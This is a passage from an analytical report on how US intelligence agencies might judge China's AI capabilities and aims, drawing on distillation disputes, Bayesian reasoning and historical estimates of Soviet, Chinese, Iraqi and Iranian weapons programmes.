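Some officials doubt that the gains will last. In an April 2026 memo, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign developers who build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence that their models are reliable, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, scores on familiar tests exaggerate what distillation achieved. The larger gaps on private tests are consistent with this, though training on public test questions would also explain them.

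China's public defence mostly concerns whether distillation is legitimate. At talks in Chengdu in July 2026, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that distillation is a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no firm commitment. The Chinese Embassy in Washington had earlier denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property, TechRadar reported.

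Distillation is common and not itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models. Neither its legality nor a breach of those terms shows whether it saved Chinese developers a week or a year.

Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American companies now build products on Chinese open models. A full account of how each country would have done alone would therefore have to remove some Chinese help from the American side. This help doesn't cancel out what Chinese companies gained from distillation, because building a product on a published model is different from using a closed model's outputs to train a competitor.

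On this evidence, analysts could have high confidence that leading Chinese companies trained models on the outputs of American models. They could judge with moderate confidence that this likely shortened the lag of at least some of those companies. Any estimate of the months saved would deserve low confidence and should include the lag assumed without distillation, so that readers can see where the number came from.

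Even if American companies block most of the copying, the next year may not settle how much Chinese companies gained from it. Washington restricted Chinese companies' access to rented chips in November 2026, around the time it was pressing for action against distillation. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, analysts will have to work out which of the two measures was responsible.

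## Judging what a rival government intends

Model scores, share registers and chip counts describe what China has. Analysts would also have to judge what its leaders want AI for and how far they would go to get it, and the leaders may not have decided some of this yet.

Analysts call a question a secret if somebody already knows the answer and a spy could in principle steal it. Joseph Nye, a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, gave the example of the size of the warhead on a Soviet SS-20 missile (*Testimony of Joseph Nye*, 1996). He contrasted secrets with mysteries, which are questions that even the people under surveillance cannot answer. For example, no spy could have found out whether Boris Yeltsin would still be in power a year later, because Yeltsin didn't know.

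Gregory Treverton, a former vice chairman of the Council, makes a similar distinction in his Smithsonian magazine article *Risks and Riddles*, but calls the questions with definite answers puzzles. Collecting more intelligence helps to solve a puzzle. The answer to a mystery depends on the future interaction of many factors, so analysts can only frame it by working out which factors matter most and how they have interacted before.

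The main questions about China's AI aims include both kinds. In this table, superintelligence means AI that far outperforms the best people at almost all intellectual work.

| Question | Secret or mystery? | What would help to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Have China's leaders approved a crash programme to build superintelligence? | Secret | A document, or someone who took part |
| What has the government privately told DeepSeek to do? | Secret | Company records or intercepted messages |
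| Will Beijing restrict foreign access to its best models? | Secret if leaders have decided, otherwise a mystery | Draft rules, and the arguments officials are having about them |
| Would Beijing take over the laboratories if the American lead doubled? | Mystery | How it treated other industries under pressure |
| Will leaders still put economic use first in 2030? | Mystery | The state of the economy, the chip supply and the leadership |

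A stolen document can make it seem that a government has decided what to do when it may not have. If the CIA obtained a real Chinese plan for taking over the AI laboratories, it would still not know whether anyone had decided to use the plan, because governments write plans for many things they never do.

In March 2026, Gabbard said that the agencies were watching for early indicators of the position Iran's current or future leaders would take on authorising nuclear weapons (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, 2026). She didn't claim to know what those leaders had decided, or that they had made a decision at all.

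Nye thought open sources matter more for mysteries. He compared secret reports to a few excellent pieces of a jigsaw, and open sources to the picture on the box. He guessed that secret material might supply 90 percent of the answer on North Korea but only 10 percent on an economic question. For Chinese AI, the share is probably somewhere in between.

### What each kind of evidence can show

China publishes a great deal about its aims. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, said the country's AI industry should reach a "world-leading level" of competitiveness by 2030, according to Futurism. The more recent AI Plus initiative promotes the use of AI in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. The latest Five-Year Plan makes robotics a major priority and calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through American-led export controls, above all in semiconductors, according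 to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026).

These texts are instructions to officials as well as publicity, so they are good evidence of what Beijing wants ministries and cities to work on. They reveal little about anything the leaders would rather hide, because a government with a secret superintelligence project would still publish a plan to put AI in hospitals.

Budgets are better evidence of intent than speeches because money spent on one project cannot be spent on another. The total matters less than what the money buys, and the totals are unreliable. If Beijing put 60 billion yuan into two enormous training sites, analysts should suspect a different aim than if it spread the same sum over thousands of factories.

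How a government organises an effort can also reveal its priorities. Chan describes China's drive for self-sufficiency in semiconductors as "Manhattan Project-like". Huawei coordinates a network of chip factories, the government supports the companies that make their tools, and a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype of an advanced chipmaking machine that China cannot buy abroad. Analysts therefore know roughly what a concentrated Chinese technology programme looks like. China's AI model developers, by contrast, still undercut one another's prices. This is only weak evidence against a single national AI project, because a small secret project could exist alongside the commercial competition.

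Purchases are harder to interpret. A company that orders 100,000 AI chips may want to train a huge model or answer questions from millions of customers. Contacts between chip buyers and Chinese intelligence, such as those alleged at Megaspeed, suggest at most that Chinese intelligence wanted chips, not why.

Reports of private conversations come closest to revealing what a leader thinks, but even an accurate one can mislead. In February 2023 William Burns, then the CIA director, said that President Xi Jinping had instructed the armed forces to be ready to invade Taiwan by 2027. Many people took this to mean that Xi planned to invade that year, but *U.S. Intelligence* (Liang 2026) points out that later intelligence contradicted this reading. Analysts could likewise mistake an order to prepare for a decision to act if they intercepted a message telling Chinese laboratories to be ready to pool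 their chips.

### How analysts and leaders read intentions

International relations scholars use the term "cheap talk" for statements a government can make without giving anything up. A peaceful government and an aggressive one can both give a reassuring speech, so observers should learn little from it. They should learn more from an action, such as withdrawing from a foreign war, that uses up resources the state can't recover or limits what it can do later.

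In a 2013 article, the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo tested three explanations of how governments judge a rival's long-term intentions. The first is that they look at the rival's costly actions, and the second is that they look at the size of its armed forces. The third, her own, is that leaders and intelligence agencies notice different things, which she called selective attention.

*In the Eye of the Beholder* draws on interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how the Carter and Reagan administrations viewed the Soviet Union and how the British viewed Nazi Germany. For the American cases, it examines what declassified National Intelligence Estimates concluded about Soviet intentions. According to a summary of the study, the evidence strongly supported selective attention and gave mixed support to the other two explanations.

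Leaders relied heavily on vivid information, especially their impressions from meeting the other side, and often ignored their own experts' evaluations (Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Q&A*). Intelligence agencies relied on what they knew best, usually the rival's weapons. They spend much of their effort counting weapons, and because the counts look precise, analysts are tempted to use them to answer the much vaguer question of what the rival wants.

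During the Carter years, observers could choose among conflicting signs of Soviet intentions. The Soviet Union signed a treaty in June 1979 that would have limited each side to 2,250 strategic missiles and bombers. But it was expanding and modernising its forces, and it intervened in 26 conflicts between 1975 and 1980, including a full invasion of Afghanistan. Yarhi-Milo found that American intelligence assessments in this period fitted two explanations equally well. Analysts may have focused on weapons because weapons reveal intentions, or because they knew how to study weapons.

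Her findings suggest that a president and the analysts will disagree for predictable reasons. They don't show that he should trust the analysts over his own impression of Xi, because she did not examine whether the observers were right.

Yarhi-Milo also draws on Robert Jervis, who studied how governments misread each other. Jervis pointed out that observers can interpret the same costly action differently because they hold different theories about what it is associated with. China reportedly made DeepSeek's researchers hand in their passports, for example. An analyst who thinks Beijing is preparing to take over the industry will see this as a first step, while one who thinks it fears foreign recruiters will see a security measure. Observers also interpret new evidence to fit their existing beliefs. If Beijing made a costly concession on AI, a suspicious official could dismiss it as a trick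 or attribute it to economic trouble.

In his 1976 book *Perception and Misperception in International Politics*, Jervis argued that people tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. That mistake is a particular danger in assessing Chinese AI, where private companies, cities and ministries all pursue their own interests.

Analysts still have a decent case for inferring intentions from capabilities, because capabilities take years to build and limit what a government can sensibly plan. Without enough chips, China could not run a crash programme however much its leaders wanted one. But the method works less well for AI than for missiles, because a missile silo has few uses, while a data centre that could train a dangerous model could also run a shopping service.

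Agencies have leanings too. Nye estimated that in about eight cases out of ten, the State Department's analysts were the most optimistic, the Defense Intelligence Agency's the most pessimistic and the CIA's in between. He attributed this to the needs of their customers, since diplomats look for a chance of agreement and generals have to prepare for the worst. A dissent that runs against an agency's usual leaning therefore deserves extra attention. For example, a conclusion that China's AI aims were modest would be more surprising from military analysts than from the State Department.

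### A worked example with chip orders

Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, shows why some evidence about intentions is nearly useless. Suppose analysts think there is a 30 percent chance that a state is running a crash programme for superintelligence. They then learn that its companies have placed large chip orders. They would expect such orders with probability 0.9 if the programme exists and 0.7 if it doesn't, since ordinary AI companies also need chips. The new probability is

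(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.76 ≈ 36%.

Now suppose that instead they obtain an order moving the best researchers from several companies to one guarded site. They would expect to find such an order with probability 0.5 if the programme exists and only 0.05 if it doesn't. The probability becomes

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.185 ≈ 81%.

The chip orders are much weaker evidence of a crash programme than the secret order, because they are almost as likely under the innocent explanation. This is true although a crash programme is more likely to produce the chip orders (0.9) than the secret order (0.5). In the terms of Directive 203, the programme remains "unlikely" after the chip orders, but the secret order makes it "very likely".

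Analysts who start from different beliefs get these results:

| Starting probability | After the chip orders | After the secret order |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 53% |
| 30% | 36% | 81% |
| 60% | 66% | 94% |

The most and least suspicious analysts disagree slightly more after the news of the chip orders than before, although each would probably feel they had learned something. The orders fit both accounts of the government's intentions, so they do little to show which is right.

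Collecting more evidence of this kind helps less than it seems to. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as strong as the chip orders, would raise a probability of 30 percent to about 60 percent. But five large chip orders during an AI boom are not independent, because the boom explains them all, so together they may be only slightly stronger evidence than one order.

The absence of large chip orders would be fairly strong evidence against a crash programme, even though their presence is only weak evidence for one. If the agencies could be sure that nobody had placed such orders, the probability of a crash programme would fall from 30 percent to 12.5 percent, because it is hard to imagine one without chips.

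The result also depends heavily on the 0.05 chance of finding the order without a crash programme. The order could be a forgery, a contingency plan or part of an ordinary military project. If that chance were 0.2, the probability of a crash programme would rise only to 52 percent. Analysts who obtained such a document should therefore spend most of their time looking for innocent explanations. All these inputs are invented, and real ones would be guesses, but writing them down lets two analysts see exactly where they disagree.

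### The debate over China's AI aims

Chan argues that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across the economy and are not trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. His best evidence is that the national programmes concentrate on putting AI into factories, hospitals and public services. He acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about building AGI, though a company's ambition is not the same as the government's. He also acknowledges that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI.

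China may emphasize the use of AI partly out of necessity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes this emphasis both to constraints on the industry and to Beijing's policy focus. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI in three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. A country that can't afford to race for the largest models has good reason to say it is pursuing something else. If necessity is part of the explanation, China's aims could change once it had more chips.

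Beijing's handling of chip imports is some evidence that the preference is genuine. In early 2026 it was slow to approve imports of Nvidia's H200s, which a government racing to build superintelligence would probably have let in quickly. Such a government might still have held them up to protect Huawei or to bargain with Washington, so the delay lowers the probability of a crash programme without ruling one out.

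The intelligence agencies describe a more competitive aim. In the 2025 Annual Threat Assessment, ODNI judged that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". "Almost certainly" applies to the existence of the strategy, not to its chances of success or to what China's leaders would sacrifice for it. ODNI's list of what China wants AI for (smart cities, surveillance, healthcare, science and weapons) overlaps a good deal with Chan's.

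Descriptions of China's aim in AI have become more ambitious as people restate it. China's 2017 plan called for a "world-leading level", which several countries could reach at the same time. In the 2025 assessment, the aim was to displace the United States in influence, which might mean having the most users rather than the best models. In March 2026, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), Gabbard said that China aims to become "the global AI leader", and gave no probability. A month later, *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* (Mahmood, 2026) cited ODNI for China's ambition "to realize world dominance in AI by 2030". The published Chinese target doesn't support the stronger wording on its own, though the agencies may have secret evidence for it.

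The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee see the release of open-weight models as a plan to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. They cite a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining cheap exports with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

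The directive is good evidence that Beijing wants foreigners to use Chinese models. The academy's researchers come much closer to describing a plan for dependence, but state researchers often propose policies that leaders never adopt. Analysts would need to know who commissioned the work and whether officials acted on it.

The committees also say that China has begun to profit, citing new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A company that gave away a product to attract users and later needed revenue might do the same. Meta put a similar condition in the licence for its open-weight Llama 2 model in 2023, and few observers, if any, took it as evidence of a US government plan.

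USCC offers a different motive for open release. When many people adopt a model, they adapt and improve it, which attracts more users. By March 2026 developers had built more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. Chinese companies could want those improvements whether or not Beijing wanted users to depend on Chinese models. Open weights are also poorly suited to coercion, because a customer who has downloaded a model can keep using it after a dispute. Beijing would have more leverage over customers who relied on updates or on a paid Chinese service.

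Mahmood, in a paper for the America First Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, sees early steps toward nationalisation in China. He cites subsidies of up to half the power costs of large AI data centres, vouchers for computing power, a planned network linking public and private data centres, and the seizure of DeepSeek researchers' passports. He argues that pooling its scattered chips would let China compete more effectively.

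Most of this evidence fits ordinary industrial policy just as well. Power subsidies and vouchers strengthen private companies, which would be odd if Beijing planned to replace them. The passport restrictions are better evidence of a planned takeover, because limiting researchers' travel risks driving talent away, but Beijing could want to protect secrets without wanting to own the companies. When a national fund invested in DeepSeek in June 2026, the founder reportedly kept voting control, which a government preparing a takeover would have had little reason to accept.

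The potential gain from pooling chips is also limited. Mahmood cites an estimate that all Chinese entities together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google. A Chinese national project that took every chip in the country would have far less computing power than Google, though it could devote more of its chips to a single model. Mahmood says only that nationalisation might become an option as the competition intensifies. Whether China will choose it is therefore a mystery that evidence of today's subsidies can't resolve.

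These positions are partly compatible, since China could want AI throughout its economy, the largest share of the world's users and some leverage over them without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. On the public evidence, wide economic use is very likely a central aim, and analysts could say so with high confidence because plans, spending and company behaviour all support this conclusion. They could call a plan to create dependence likely, but with low confidence, since most of the evidence would look the same if companies were only seeking customers. A judgment that China has no crash programme would also deserve low confidence, because much of what outsiders can see would look the same if a small one existed.

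### The wording of the 2026 judgment on Taiwan

The agencies made their most prominent recent judgment about Chinese intentions in the 2026 threat assessment, where they said that China's leaders did "not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no fixed timeline for unification. Fox News reported that the 2024 and 2025 assessments had described China's growing military capabilities but made no definite judgment about whether it planned to use force.

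The judgment is narrowly worded. "Currently" limits it to March 2026, "plan to execute" allows for contingency plans that nobody has decided to use, and "invasion" leaves out a blockade or missile strikes. The judgment would still have been correct if Xi had decided in April 2026 to invade in 2028.

The sentence includes no probability, so readers can't tell whether the agencies were 60 or 95 percent sure. Gabbard was more careful in her testimony, saying that China "likely prefers" to set the conditions for peaceful reunification. But a preference is weaker than a plan, because China could prefer peaceful reunification and still use force.

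Focus Taiwan's *China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026) reports that the agencies did list factors that could change the leaders' minds: the readiness of China's armed forces, "the actions and politics of Taiwan" and whether the United States would intervene. Treverton recommends handling a mystery this way, by identifying the factors that will decide it.

The agencies' judgment was consistent with earlier warnings, though it looked like a reversal to people who remembered them. In late 2025 the Pentagon had said that China was preparing to be able to win a fight for Taiwan by 2027, according to the Taipei Times (2026). The Pentagon was describing a capability, while the agencies were describing an intention.

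Brent Sadler, a retired navy captain at the Heritage Foundation, replied that "intentions can change in a New York second" and that the real issue is where China's money and materials are going. Kowalewski (2026) objected in *Washington's China-Taiwan Annual Threat Assessment* that although Xi may well prefer peaceful unification, China's pressure seems to be pushing Taiwan away. China's share of Taiwan's outward investment fell from 44 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2023. If Xi concludes peaceful means have failed, he may decide force is necessary.

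Neither objection shows that the judgment was wrong when the agencies made it. Sadler's point is also limited, because a leader who changed his mind overnight would still need time to assemble an invasion fleet. Satellites would probably show ships and troops gathering before an attack, so the United States would have some warning even if the agencies missed the decision.

An estimate on AI might include a similar sentence, such as "Chinese leaders do not currently plan to nationalise the leading AI laboratories." It would need a probability, a list of developments that could change the leaders' minds and an estimate of how much warning the agencies would get. The warning could be much shorter than for an invasion, because Beijing could order a company to hand control of its data centres to a state laboratory without moving any chips, and satellite images would not show the change.

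## How earlier estimates of rival technology turned out

American agencies have been estimating rivals' secret technology since the 1940s, and historians can now compare some of the old estimates with the facts. The cases below aren't a fair sample, because historians and investigators mostly study estimates that failed, and the government chose which files to release. They are therefore better evidence of how errors arise than of how common errors are.

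### The first Soviet atomic bomb

On 31 October 1946 the office that wrote national estimates judged that the Soviet Union would probably develop an atomic bomb between 1950 and 1953. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) reports that in December 1947 analysts doubted that a bomb was possible before 1953. By July 1948 they considered mid-1953 the most probable date and mid-1950 the earliest. In the memo reproduced in the Atomic Archive's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, they called the earlier date only "remotely possible". They repeated both dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet Union tested its first bomb.

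The most probable date was almost four years too late, and even the earliest was about ten months too late. The 1946 forecast, which rested on very little evidence, was closer than later ones.

The analysts' main mistake was underestimating the Soviet uranium supply. They relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union, and they knew that Britain and the United States had bought most of the rich ore elsewhere. They didn't know that the Soviets were already mining poorer but usable deposits in the Urals.

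The analysts also used the American project as a timetable. In June 1947 they believed that the Soviets had at most a small experimental reactor, like the one the Americans had first run in December 1942. The Americans had tested a bomb 31 months later, so the analysts added 31 months to June 1947 and got January 1950, which they called the "absolute lower limit" for the date of the first Soviet bomb. But the Soviets had help the Americans had lacked, including stolen plans, a published American report on the project and the knowledge that a bomb would work.

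There was good evidence that the uranium figure was wrong. An informant at a chemical plant in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. The only use for that much calcium of such purity was making uranium metal, and shipping papers showed some of it going to a Soviet uranium plant. Thirty tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The analysts replied that the known ore reserves could not support a project of that size. They could have concluded instead that the reserves were larger than they thought.

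Analysts explained away a second clue in the summer of 1949. They had signs that the Soviets had finished a plant for extracting plutonium, but suggested that it might have been built before there was any plutonium to extract, according to an estimate held by the National Security Archive.

Washington still found out about the test quickly. Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949* describes an interim surveillance network that had been running routinely since that spring, although analysts did not expect a test soon. American aircraft picked up radioactive debris within days. By 25 October, the CIA's *Estimate of Status of Atomic Warfare in the USSR* (1949) was contrasting the explosion with the forecast date of mid-1950. A government that tests every new Chinese model on release will likewise learn what the model can do, even if its forecasts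 were wrong.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and in October it launched the first satellite. That December, American analysts wrote that the missile programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash effort. For the next four years US intelligence agencies argued about how many missiles the Soviets would deploy.

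Parkinson and Potter's *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history released in 2011, shows how little evidence CIA analysts had about Soviet ICBMs. They could follow test flights, and U-2 spy planes had photographed part of the Soviet Union. In February 1959, Nikita Khrushchev announced that the country was mass-producing ICBMs, and the analysts accepted this as fact that June. But nobody had identified a launch site outside the test range. In the estimate the analysts issued in February 1960, the low forecast assumed the output of one missile factory and the high forecast assumed two.

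The table shows how forecasts for the middle of 1963 changed. The final figure comes from later American analysis.

| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Army and Navy | Air Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | Favoured the low end for the early years | 640 |
| August 1960 | 400 | 200 | 700 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 100–200 | 550 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | Agreed with the main forecast | About 250 |
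| Launchers actually deployed | 91 | | |

The nearer forecasts were worse. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 launchers by the middle of 1961, and there were four.

The Air Force argued that the missiles existed and that American intelligence was missing them. This was possible, since the U-2 had not covered large areas of the Soviet Union. However, Roland Inlow, who ran the CIA's missile branch, calculated that a programme of the expected size would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and there was no sign of them. In the spring of 1960, a joint working group checked about 95 suspected launch locations and could confirm only the test range.

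On 1 May 1960 the Soviets shot down a U-2 that was on its way to photograph several of the suspected sites, which ended the flights. The first usable satellite film came back in August. By the following summer, satellites had photographed launch complexes under construction, which analysts could recognise because they looked like installations at the test range. This evidence agreed with other sources, including Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for Britain and the United States, who told his handlers in the spring of 1961 that the ICBM force was practically non-existent.

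In September the agencies cut their estimate of existing launchers to between 10 and 25. According to the CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they now had good coverage of more than half of the areas where launchers were most likely. The lack of launchers in the photographs was therefore evidence that few existed, which it had not been in 1960.

American analysts worked out why they had overestimated Soviet ICBM deployment. The first Soviet ICBM was reliable but too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in about 1958 Soviet leaders had apparently decided to build only a few and wait for a better one. The analysts had seen the tests continue and assumed that mass deployment would follow. Someone forecasting China's supply of AI chips could make the same mistake by assuming that Huawei will mass-produce its current chip, when it may be waiting for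 the next one.

The new forecast for 1963 was good because the analysts based it on construction. For the high figure, they assumed that the Soviets were building eight complexes and would start four more by the end of the year, each with eight launchers. With 25 existing launchers, that makes 12 × 8 + 25 = 121. For the low figure, they assumed eight complexes in all and 10 existing launchers, or 8 × 8 + 10 = 74. They declined to give a number for any date after mid-1963.

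The older methods had worked better for shorter-range missiles aimed mainly at Europe. The estimate of 250 to 300 launchers hardly changed when the photographs arrived.

### China's first nuclear test

In August 1964 American satellites photographed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nor, in western China, with bunkers and instrument sites under construction around it. U.S. intelligence agencies had to judge whether China would test a nuclear device within a few months.

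The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (26 August 1964) concluded that Lop Nor was a test site and could be ready in about two months. Yet it judged "on balance" that the test would not come until after the end of 1964. The only Chinese reactor the CIA knew of that could make plutonium had probably started in late 1963 or early 1964. The CIA thought China would need at least 18 months from then to prepare a device, which made mid-1965 the earliest date for a test.

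This argument held only if the known reactor was China's only source of bomb material. The analysts judged a second source unlikely, though they had photographed only about half of the places where another reactor might be. They admitted that it was "incongruous" to finish a test site with no device nearly ready, but noted that other Chinese projects had progressed unevenly. They warned that the evidence did not support a very confident judgment.

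On 15 October 1964, the day before China tested its device, the CIA's scientific intelligence office withdrew the August judgment. Chamberlain (1964) reported in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that the site was essentially finished and that the reactor might have started earlier than analysts had thought. He wrote that a test could come at any time and would come within six to eight months.

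He was right about the timing but was still thinking mainly about plutonium. The debris showed that the Chinese had used enriched uranium. The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965) suggested that a plant at Lanzhou had partly enriched the uranium and that the Chinese had finished enriching it by another process. Chinese histories later revealed that the Lanzhou plant, which the August estimate had described as incomplete and behind schedule, had been making weapon-grade uranium since January 1964.

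As in 1949, analysts had given a supposed shortage of material more weight than better evidence. A tower surrounded by instruments has hardly any use except for a test, and a country has little reason to finish one years early. Similarly, if satellites showed a Chinese company connecting power and cooling to a huge new data centre, analysts should be slow to conclude that it will stand empty just because they cannot find enough chips to fill it.

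### Biological weapons in civilian institutes

The closest historical parallel to AI is the Soviet biological weapons programme, because much of the work took place in institutes that also did legitimate research. Soviet leaders approved a massive expansion of the programme just before the country signed the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation, did much of the work. Davis (1999), in *Nuclear blindness*, writes that it had 52 sites and at least 50,000 employees, and that ordinary biotechnology was never much more than 15 percent of its activity.

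American analysts had to judge whether the programme existed and what it was for. Their best early clue came in the spring of 1979, when anthrax killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk. The Soviets blamed contaminated meat. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) shows that in October the CIA thought there was not enough evidence of a weapons accident. Analysts then found satellite images of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military compound, and in about 1980 they called the evidence circumstantial but "compelling". The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* also attributed the outbreak to an accident at the military site.

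The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to review the evidence. He doubted the agencies' view that there had been an accident at the compound, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident in 1992, and Meselson's own team then confirmed that the agencies had been right by tracing nearly all the victims to a narrow strip of land downwind of the compound. Meselson and intelligence analysts still disagreed about the amount released. He estimated a gram at most, which could have come from permitted defensive research, while the analysts thought it was pounds.

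Analysts also understood the dual-use problem well. The CIA's *New Directions in Soviet BCW Agent Development and Their Implications* (1984) judged that the Soviets were using genetic engineering to develop new agents. It warned that scientific evidence alone could hardly distinguish this work from drug research, and that even inspections might not detect it in time.

A year later, the CIA's *Soviet Program for Development of New BCW Agents* (1985) described how laboratories would keep small seed cultures and ship them to civilian factories when needed. It said those factories could probably switch to making weapons in "days to weeks". This was close to the truth. Leitenberg describes at least seven or eight reserve plants that together could have begun producing thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order.

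Western intelligence estimates missed how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was. Western governments began to learn its size only when the director of a Soviet institute defected to Britain in October 1989. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Federation of American Scientists review of the standard history, quotes the book's judgement that American intelligence from the 1970s was "meager and often of dubious value", and only somewhat better in the 1980s.

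The agencies were confidently wrong on a related question. The 1984 and 1985 papers both treat "yellow rain", a supposed toxin attack in Southeast Asia, as established, and the CIA issued an estimate on the implications of Soviet toxin use. Later investigations, some involving Meselson, found the accusations unsubstantiated. For both Meselson and the agencies, the record on one dispute was therefore a poor guide to the other.

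The defectors could not explain what the Soviet biological weapons were for. Zilinskas (2016) points out in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that Biopreparat's managers lacked the clearances to know about decisions at the top. Experts still disagree about which weapons existed. Davis wrote that missiles with plague warheads were available before 1985, while Leitenberg found no evidence of any such warhead for ICBMs.

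A Soviet factory at least needed special equipment before it could make weapons, but a company can switch a data centre to weapons work without any. A defector from a Chinese laboratory could reveal the switch, but might not know why the leaders had ordered it.

### Soviet computers

The CIA's assessments of Soviet computing were more accurate, as far as the declassified record shows. *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead at three years or more in internal memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage, and predicted that the lead would grow slightly during the rest of the 1980s. The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 without catching up.

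Other papers from the same agencies gave similar figures. The CIA reported in November 1985 that Soviet hardware was four to ten years behind, and the CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II* contains a figure of up to 15 years for some important areas of computing.

Nobody seems to have published a check of the individual lags, so only the general direction of the forecast is known to be right. It was also easier than predicting when a rival would have a bomb, because the analysts were extending a slow trend and had identified lasting causes for it. The causes given in the CIA (1985) report include weak computer-aided design, partly a result of poor computers, and officials' fear that people might use computers against the state.

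The analysts also gave a separate lag for each kind of equipment, which is more informative than a single average. Separate test scores for AI models are more informative than an average for the same reason.

### Iraq's aluminium tubes

In 2001 and 2002 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. Analysts had to judge whether it wanted them for centrifuges to enrich uranium or for artillery rockets.

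The CIA's *Key Judgments* (2002), from that October's estimate, reports that most agencies considered the tubes and related purchases "compelling evidence" that Iraq had revived its enrichment effort. *Iraq*, a chapter by the presidential commission that later investigated, summarises the resulting judgment that Iraq could assemble a nuclear device by the end of the decade.

The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought the tubes were probably not for centrifuges. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed, and the Carnegie Endowment quotes its reasons. Iraq wanted a very large number of tubes, had tested them in ways that did not suggest centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase. All three were easier to explain if the tubes were for rockets.

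The dissenters lost anyway. According to a report on the dispute by the Institute for Science and International Security (2003), about ten agencies had one vote each, and the CIA won with the support of the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and several military services. Voting was a poor way to settle an engineering question, because none of these supporters had the Department of Energy's experience of building centrifuges.

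After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no revived nuclear programme and concluded that the tubes were most likely for rockets. Iraq had been using similar tubes in rockets since the 1980s.

The Wilson Center's introduction to the US Department of Energy's *Iraq* (2002) notes that the department's analysts rejected the tubes as evidence but still accepted that Iraq was reviving its nuclear programme. They were right only on the first point. The State Department, more consistently, was not persuaded by the tubes or by the overall case. When a judgment loses its main evidence, analysts should ask whether they would have reached it from the evidence that remains.

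The public had little chance to notice the dispute, because the version of the estimate released in October 2002 did not name the dissenting departments. The US government released their dissents in July 2003, after the invasion, according to the Parliament of Australia's *A Comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*.

### Iran's halted weapons work

Five years after the Iraq estimate, the agencies reversed their judgement on Iran. In 2005 they had judged with high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In November 2007 they judged, also with high confidence, that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They had only moderate confidence that the programme had not restarted by mid-2007, and they thought Iran was at least keeping the option open.

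A footnote defined the programme as weapon design, weaponisation and secret uranium work. It excluded the enrichment Iran had declared as civilian, which continued. Many readers missed this and took the estimate to mean that Iran had given up the means to build a bomb. But producing enriched uranium is usually the hardest part of building one, and enrichment for a power station uses the same machines. Michael McConnell, the Director of National Intelligence, told senators in February 2008 that he would have presented the findings differently in hindsight.

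The main judgment has mostly held up. In 2015 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003 and that some activities had continued afterwards, but it found no credible sign of any after 2009. The organised programme did stop, but "halted" was slightly too strong because some work continued.

The analysts had better evidence of purpose than they'd had for Iraq. The New York Times reported at the time that this evidence included notes in which Iranian military officials complained about the decision to stop. The analysts also asked about weapon design, which has no civilian use, instead of trying to infer Iran's aims from its centrifuges.

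### Patterns and exceptions

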